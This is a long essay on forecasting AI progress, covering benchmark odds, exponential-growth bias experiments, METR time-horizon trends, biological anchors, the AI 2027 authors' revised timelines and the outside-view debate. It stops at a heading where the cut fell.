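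The speed record for crossing the Atlantic improved slowly for decades and then jumped, but someone who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump. Grace thinks the jump made by the intercontinental missile could also have been predicted. An unpowered projectile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so rockets were certain to break the record by a huge margin as soon as they could make the trip.

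Contests have a similar threshold. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player can expect about 9% of the points in a match against an opponent rated 400 points higher, 50% against an equal, and 91% against an opponent rated 400 points lower. A program that gains 50 rating points a year would go from scoring about 9% to about 91% against the same champion in 16 years, with most of the change in the middle. People who watched only match results could easily have thought that computer chess was stuck, and later that it had made a breakthrough.

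### Test scores between 0 and 100%

Benchmark scores can produce the same illusion, because they can't go below 0 or above 100%. A more natural measure of steady progress is the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Suppose that AI improves steadily, with its odds doubling every period. The table compares its scores with the forecast of someone who saw the first two scores and expected a gain of two points every period.

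| Period | Score | Points gained | Forecast of 2 points per period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | – | – |
| 2 | 4% | 2 | – |
| 3 | 8% | 4 | 6% |
| 4 | 14% | 6 | 8% |
| 5 | 25% | 11 | 10% |
| 6 | 40% | 15 | 12% |
| 7 | 57% | 17 | 14% |
| 8 | 72% | 15 | 16% |
| 9 | 84% | 12 | 18% |
| 10 | 91% | 7 | 20% |

The AI improves at the same rate throughout this example, but it fails almost every question for the first three periods, then seems to take off, and then seems to slow down. The forecaster who adds two points per period expects the AI to need 23 more periods to reach 50%, but it needs fewer than five, a delay ratio of 0.2.

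Adding the same number of points each period can also make a forecast too optimistic. Someone who saw the score rise by 17 points to 57% would predict 91% two periods later, when the real score is 84%, and an impossible 108% the period after that. Doubling the score each period also fails once the score passes 50%, since 57% can't become 114%.

Todd says his forecasts were too slow partly because he added points to scores instead of multiplying them. His rule of thumb is that a rise from 2% to 4% is like one from 10% to 20%. This is about right in terms of odds, which roughly double in the first case and grow 2.25-fold in the second. The rule stops working at higher scores, where going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the mistake and stopped doubting that the faster trend would last, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

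Misreading the scale doesn't explain every forecast that was too slow. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, superforecasters predicted a score of 13% on MATH, which amounted to almost exactly one doubling of the odds in a year. The actual score was 50%, which took nearly four doublings. The shape of their forecast was reasonable, but they greatly underestimated the speed of progress.

The example also assumes that the odds keep doubling, which may not happen on a real test. If a benchmark has many easy questions and a few extremely hard ones, the score will rise quickly and then stall. Mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect system below 100%.

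### How people extrapolate growth

Psychologists have studied a closely related error since the 1970s. They show people a quantity that grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by the same factor at every step, and ask them to predict its later value.

Wagenaar and Sagaria ran an early experiment of this kind in 1975. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise the result with a model. If a series grows by a factor of *e*ᵇ at each step, people continue it as if the factor were roughly *e*^(β*b*), where β is usually below 0.2. They know to keep multiplying, but they use far too small a factor.

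In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before. A person with a β of 0.2 would continue it by multiplying by only about 1.2. Four steps later the series reaches about 8,100, but this person would answer about 330.

Wagenaar and Timmers then tested whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden three, five or seven numbers from the same rising curve and asked for a later value, allowing 20 seconds for each problem. More data made the answers worse: students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three. All the groups almost ignored the rate of growth. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted that more data would make the answers worse because they thought people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers. By the same logic, someone who follows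 AI through frequent small updates might underestimate it more than someone who checks once a year, but the experiment didn't test this.

The problem is specific to accelerating growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on charts. The participants continued straight lines precisely and with little bias.

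In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. The average answers formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

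Predictions over longer periods can be much less accurate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told one group that cases of a disease were growing by 26% a day and another that they were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer for both groups was about a million cases.

| How the question described growth | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
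| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

The median answer was too low by a factor of 67 using the percentage and by a factor of four using the doubling time.

### Whether training removes the error

Better presentation and instruction reduce the error, but they don't reliably remove it. Two thirds of Schonger and Sele's participants still underestimated the faster growth when they knew the doubling time. Charts with a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount, seem to help more. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each judged 20 charts during the pandemic. Their estimates were far too low with ordinary scales and close with logarithmic ones. In *Inverse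 statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people did considerably better with falling numbers than with rising ones.

Lammers and colleagues reduced the bias with brief instruction. They gave participants extra arithmetic steps to help them work up to the answer gradually, according to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a later study that repeated the experiment with students.

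Calculators alone don't stop people from misjudging exponential growth. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes mistakes in arithmetic, which a calculator can fix, from a failure to understand the problem, which it can't. Participants in that experiment also strongly overestimated their own accuracy, even though they could earn money for good answers. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, cites studies that found the bias even in people with advanced training in mathematics.

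None of these experiments tested AI researchers on questions about AI. A specialist with a spreadsheet and a week to think should make better estimates than a student with 20 seconds. The experiments make it plausible that intuition pulls AI forecasts towards dates that are too late, but they can't show by how much.

### When it is right to expect a slowdown

People who guess low when forecasting exponential growth may be using common sense. Schonger and Sele acknowledge that such growth usually has a ceiling, so a curve that flattens may suit long-run forecasts better. An epidemic, for example, eventually runs out of people to infect. Outside the laboratory, lowering every steep forecast will sometimes be more accurate than assuming that every curve will continue.

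This defence explains only part of the experimental results. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth would continue "uninhibited", so expecting a slowdown was not a valid reason for a low answer. The Americans in the coronavirus study were estimating cases that had already occurred. The size of the errors is also hard to justify. Schonger and Sele's figures correspond to 974 cases growing for 30 days. At 26% a day, the count passes the median answer of 15,000 on day 12, so a participant who gave that answer because they expected a ceiling would have had to believe that the epidemic would stop growing less than halfway through the 30 days.

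A benchmark has a known maximum score, but that maximum is a limit of the test, not of AI. In the worked example, the odds double when the score rises from 84% to 91%, just as they do when it rises from 2% to 4%. A forecaster should therefore expect the score to flatten near the maximum even if AI progress has not slowed down, and would need harder tests to tell whether it has.

An unknown ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Scores of 2%, 4% and 8% fit unlimited doubling almost as well as they fit a curve that levels off at 40% or 100%.

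Rapid growth in a technology sometimes slows soon and sometimes continues for decades. The size of British warships grew along a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. An observer who expected a slowdown would have been right, since shipbuilders took about forty years to build anything larger than the *Great Eastern* on many measures. By contrast, the brightness of the most intense artificial light grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years from the 1940s, mostly because of lasers. A prediction in 1950 that this growth couldn't last would have been wrong for more than half a century. To justify a later date for AI, a forecaster needs to identify a particular limit and estimate when progress will reach it.

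## Extrapolating trends

A forecaster who can't identify such a limit can assume that the measured trend will continue. Trend extrapolation requires three estimates: how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, and how capable it must be to reach the milestone. On software tasks, forecasts that followed the most recent trend have lately been more accurate than those of a panel of experts. But an error in any of the three estimates can shift the forecast date by years, and some well-known extrapolations have been badly wrong.

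### METR's time horizon

Forecasters most often cite the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure because it is hard to tell from benchmark scores what an AI can do in practice.

METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The version that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Software can check whether each task has been done. An AI makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to this:

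odds of success = (H ÷ t)^β

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, H is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the AI's odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals H, the AI is as likely to succeed as to fail. If β is 1 and H is 8 hours, the odds of success on a two-hour task are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, so the AI's 80% time horizon is two hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon doesn't show how long an AI can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

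If the horizon doubles every D months, then after *t* months it is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

In March 2025 METR estimated, from models released since 2019, that AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the whole period stayed at 196 days, or about 6.4 months, but the new tasks gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the choice of tasks affects the estimate, though less than the choice of starting year does.

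### Checking the expert panel against the trend

The LEAP panel's spring 2026 forecasts show how much the doubling time matters. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and 8.4 months of the year remained. With D at seven months, the horizon at the end of December would be:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

The median expert's forecast exactly matches an extrapolation of the older, slower trend, whether or not the experts worked it out this way. A doubling time of four months would instead give about 6.4 hours. Benjamin Todd's forecast of 6 hours requires two doublings, which means a doubling time of 4.2 months.

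The median expert predicted that the horizon would reach 8 hours in 2030, later than either trend implies. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete around September 2027 on the seven-month trend and February 2027 on the four-month trend. Even the first day of 2030 would imply a doubling time of about 18 months, far longer than any METR has measured. An expert could defend the date by naming something that will slow progress, but the forecasts for the end of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a slowdown that has already begun.

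The Mythos result of 3 hours 6 minutes is slightly more than double the baseline, and it came less than three weeks after the survey opened. Neither trend accounts for such a jump, because the formula describes a smooth curve, while companies release models one at a time. A single measurement can easily be several months ahead of or behind the curve.

### The November 2026 measurement

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The new test adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

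This allows a rough test of METR's January figures. The best model METR had measured by then was Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, with a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. The table projects that figure one year ahead at each doubling time.

| Doubling time | Estimated from models released | Horizon a year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 37 hours |
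| 89 days | Since 2024 | 92 hours |

If "a working week" means 40 hours at 50% success, the trend since 2023 came closest. Someone who accepted the 131-day doubling time but believed that AI always takes longer might have multiplied it by 1.5, the larger delay that Levermore tried on researchers' forecasts. They would then have used a doubling time of 196 days and expected half the actual horizon.

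The test is imprecise, though, partly because the new tasks differ from the old ones. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 was also wide, at 170 to 729 minutes, so the middle forecast could have been anywhere from 20 to 84 hours.

The update also found areas where models are weaker. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can tell success from failure. A trend in tasks that a computer can grade may be of little use for predicting when AI will be good at choosing what to research.

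### Trends and experts in energy

Extrapolation has a longer record outside AI, where a product's price gives a clear measure of progress. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested it on historical data for 53 technologies. They forecast costs from past years onward, using only the data available up to each year, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Their model assumed that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, plus random shocks with lasting effects.

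This lets a forecaster estimate the likely error in advance. In the simplest version, where the shocks in different years are unrelated, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is:

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The typical error in a forecast of the logarithm of a technology's cost is K√(τ + τ²/*m*), where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of years of past data. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/*m* term comes from having measured the trend imperfectly. If K is 0.15, the cost ten years ahead will typically be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast with 30 years of data, and within a factor of 2.3 with five years. AI's faster trend is only about three years old, so if it is extended by ten years, much of the error will probably come from having the wrong rate.

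*Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with earlier forecasts from experts and from two simple trend models. One model extrapolates the fall in cost over time, and the other links the fall to cumulative production. The models did better overall, but both they and the experts underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges, as people did in Kahneman and Tversky's work.

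Six technologies are a small sample, and governments were spending heavily to make several of them cheaper. The comparison still counts against the assumption that experts' dates should be moved later, because these experts expected slower progress than actually occurred. Extrapolating the trend also underestimated progress, but by less.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra produced the most influential extrapolation in AI forecasting in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated when someone could afford enough computing to train a "transformative" AI, one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She based the amount needed on several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by every nervous system in evolutionary history,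 about 10⁴¹. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount of computing needed. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The weak point of Cotra's forecast turned out to be its assumption that better algorithms would halve the required computing every two to three years. The forecast is more sensitive to this rate than it may appear. If AI needs a billion times more computing than anyone can afford, the gap is about 30 doublings. If affordable computing doubles every 18 months and algorithms halve the requirement every 30 months, the gap closes in 28 years. If algorithms halve it every 8 months instead, the gap closes in 14 years.

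Scott Alexander returned to the forecast in 2026, and he and his readers argued about the cause of the error in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander blamed the estimate of algorithmic progress. He said Cotra had relied on the only study available and rounded its figure cautiously, but that rounding the other way would still have given a date that was much too late. One reader suspected that social pressure had influenced her forecast. He pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways. Alexander had considered this explanation and found it less convincing the more closely he looked.

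Nobody can score Cotra's forecast of 2050 yet, but people can check its inputs, and algorithmic progress was clearly faster than she assumed. Her anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the median depended heavily on how much weight she gave each one, and measurement could not settle the right weights.

### How long a horizon is long enough

METR's trend has a similar limitation. Extrapolating it may predict when AI will be able to complete a month-long software task, but to date a larger milestone, a forecaster must decide which time horizon corresponds to it.

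The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, has tried to extrapolate trends to a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. An AI qualifies when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, at first thought an AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to qualify. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut the figure to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

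The table shows when the 80% time horizon would reach various lengths if it grew steadily from 1.5 hours in April 2026. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Length of task | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One working day (8 hours) | 2027 | 2027 |
| One working month | 2030 | 2028 |
| One working year | 2032 | 2029 |
| Three working years | 2033 | 2030 |

Cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by only six to eleven months, because the horizon triples in 1.6 doublings. For milestones this far away, the doubling time matters more. In April, Kokotajlo's date was mid-2028, earlier than any steady trend in the table gives for a horizon of one working year. The difference comes partly from disagreement over whether the horizon's growth will speed up. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed that disagreement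 among the method's "huge weaknesses" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were also not sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

Cotra, who now works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the scale might break down at long durations because few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Ten people can't usefully split the debugging of one small fault, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore complete projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it. To the extent that it does work, the table's later dates are too late.

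Evidence from work outside METR's tests suggests shorter time horizons. METR expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also much tidier than a normal job, and it compares AI with a newcomer to the project rather than an employee who knows it well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated 80% time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

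A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if internal work improved at the same rate as the tests, doubling every four months, it would be about 20 months behind. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. If the gap keeps growing, assuming a fixed lag will underestimate the delay, and a forecaster would need to measure a separate trend for real work.

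### Trend breaks and worn-out tests

Extrapolation assumes that the rate won't change, and in AI it has changed at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures of ability and checked which best predicted the later results. On three of the four, a pair of straight lines did best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024.

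Of the four measures, only WeirdML showed no acceleration. It is a machine-learning test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three mainly cover programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may apply to a narrower range of abilities than it appears to.

After 2024, forecasts that extended the slow trend were too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace continued. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. In November, METR reported a time horizon of a working week, which is between her two forecasts.

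Forecasts can be just as wrong when they assume a break from the trend that hasn't appeared in the data. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than before but without any very large jump.

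In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the usual relationship between METR's results and Anthropic's own index to estimate that Mythos had an 80% time horizon of around 6 hours. He named that figure as the one to watch, and METR then measured a time horizon about half as long.

The faster pace could also end. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been increasing spending on reinforcement learning from a low base, which can't continue once it makes up a large share of their computing. Forecasters can check this argument for delay because it includes a specific cause and date. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, also about tenfold a year, shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

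Measuring the trend has become harder as AI has improved. The January 2026 test had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 could solve most of the long software tasks at least some of the time, so METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

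Errors in the human timings have a limited effect on forecast dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and uncertain timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but with a four-month doubling time, that would shift a forecast date by about five months.

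A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, which also complicates extrapolation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the historical growth in time horizons may have come from AI moving through this range. Outside it, Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes people, as the extrapolation assumes.

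### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The AI Futures Project's trend-based forecasts have moved both later and earlier. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would take over programming in early 2027 and AI research later that year. Around the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland released a new model with considerably later dates. That revision could be read as another example of AI taking longer than predicted, but in April and again in August they moved their dates earlier.

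| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from new data. METR's new tasks showed a faster trend, and newly tested models stayed on it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They also noted that real progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario allowed 23 months from publication to a superhuman coder. At 65% of that speed, it would take about 35 months, which gives March 2028.

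In August they added a method that doesn't require choosing a time horizon. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

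The starting figure for uplift is very uncertain. A METR study published in February found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who valued AI highly were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027. The published ranges reflect this uncertainty. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

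In November the forecasts moved again, by much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That milestone is reached when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so the change is larger than a comparison with the table suggests. In August even Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

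The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The group took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This miss casts doubt on the model, and the group said it could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

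The group produced new dates in several ways. Continuing the recent pace gave the second half of 2027, and continuing staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. This date deserves the least trust, because if a model gave a probability under 4% to what seems to have happened, the runs that match are its most unusual ones and may match for the wrong reasons. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it appears, because nearly all of them use data from one company.

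### Whether progress is accelerating

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous 19 months, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3.

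Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. AI improves through more computing and better methods. If each had contributed half and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the rate of improvement depends on the square root of each, tripling that rate with the same computing takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported about twelve.

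The calculation depends on how much extra labour can speed up progress without extra computing, and other forecasters disagree about that. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that four times the labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast. The author thought a fourfold labour speed-up very unlikely at the time and guessed 1.55 instead. If Redwood Research's conversion is right, METR's result requires far less than a tenfold increase in labour.

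Experiments give a little independent evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster with the help of one of two models. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This gain between model generations was measured, but only in a pilot with a single task.

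METR's estimate is uncertain. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other ways of analysing the index gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

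Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing and investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the October report is at least based on published measurements.

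Both companies could be right about themselves. A speed-up at Anthropic alone would still bring forward the date when some company first builds an automated researcher, since only one company has to succeed. It would have much less effect on a forecast that depends on the whole industry, such as when most firms will have AI that can do their office work.

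## How much weight each method deserves

Most projects finish late, and the founders of AI were wrong by factors of three or four, which suggests adding years to AI forecasts. However, AI has mostly beaten forecasts of its test scores since 2021, which is a reason to shorten them. A forecaster can use probability theory to combine the two kinds of evidence, but first has to decide which past cases are relevant.

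### The reference-class problem

An AI forecast belongs to several reference classes. It is a prediction about AI, like Simon's. It may be a company's plan for its own product, like a construction schedule. It also concerns a fast-improving technology, like the energy technologies whose costs fell faster than experts expected. The table shows how each class would change a 2026 forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2031.

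| Reference class | Delay ratio | Corrected date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell's chess prediction | 3.9 | about 2045 |
| Average software project | 1.2 to 2 | 2032 to 2036 |
| Median hydroelectric dam | 1.27 | 2032 |
| Michie's 1973 poll of computer scientists | at least 1.08 | 2031 or later |
| Experts' forecasts of energy costs | below 1 | before 2031 |

The choice of reference class can move the predicted date by more than a decade before the forecaster considers any evidence about the milestone itself. Armstrong and colleagues observe that people who use an outside view rarely justify their choice of class beyond saying that the cases seem similar.

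They suggest testing a pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test. It is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it, as long as industrial civilisation and perhaps free markets had continued. The founders' record does badly, because four men made nearly all of those predictions. If they had not shared their dates, the best evidence from the period would be Michie's poll, with a ratio only slightly above 1 so far.

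A forecaster can also avoid choosing a single class. *The outside view isn't magic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the outside view to a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature of a project affects the time it takes. The features might include the budget, the team's size and the team's own estimate. Too few AI milestones have been completed to run such a regression, but forecasters can still look for the features that separate late forecasts from early ones, such as whether the forecaster is doing the work and whether anyone has measured the rate of progress.

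### The dispute over the outside view

Much of the case for the outside view comes from ordinary projects. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgment and decision-making. After a year of weekly meetings, everyone thought the work was going well. *Inside outside bias*, a blog post about the episode, reports that the team members expected to need another 18 to 30 months. One of them, the dean of a school of education, agreed until Kahneman asked him about similar teams, which he recalled had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his first guess, but he had taken an "inside view", forecasting from the details of the case.

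The method also works in business. *The outside view*, a guide to corporate decisions, cites a 2012 study by Lovallo and colleagues in which an outside view of private equity investments did better than comparisons with a few familiar deals. The guide recommends starting from the reference class and adjusting cautiously for anything unusual about the case.

The economist Robin Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, asked whether people overestimate technical change for the same reason, because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar innovations took. He later applied this thinking to AI. According to AI Impacts, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that from an outside view the AI boom looked no different from earlier ones.

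Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, accepts the evidence about everyday tasks but objects to treating AI the same way. He describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so detailed planning made the forecasts worse.

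Yudkowsky calls disputes over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". One LessWrong contributor had grouped the arrival of superhuman AI with religious prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with four earlier accelerations in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and concluded that the economy might double every week or two after the next one. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, and would conclude that forecasts of business as usual will look absurdly cautious. All three were taking an outside view, and whatever happens, one of them will be able to claim afterwards that he 
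chose the right class.

Yudkowsky also explains that the method works for homework because a student has done many past assignments, which resemble one another about as closely as they resemble the next one. Hanson uses only four accelerations, which are very different from one another and spread over more than 500 million years.

Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He argued that every forecast relies on abstractions, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should ask how well each abstraction has worked in the past. He also denied trying to end the argument, saying he had spent a long time discussing Yudkowsky's reasons.

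Yudkowsky's barrel test is a good way to choose a reference class. But his alternative, reasoning about causes, produced only what he called "weak, vague predictions", which can't replace a base rate when someone needs a date. Hanson's demand for a track record is fair, and it applies to the delay heuristic too. A company's next release date passes both tests, because it closely resembles many earlier release dates that people can check. Simon's 1957 prediction has much less in common with a 2026 forecast of a benchmark score, because he had no measured trend to follow and was writing about a different kind of software.

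Extrapolating a measured trend is also a kind of outside view, with the earlier data in the same series as the reference class. Earlier AI models are a closer match for new ones than dams are, but the class is small because AI's current fast trend is only about three years old.

### What seventy years without success prove

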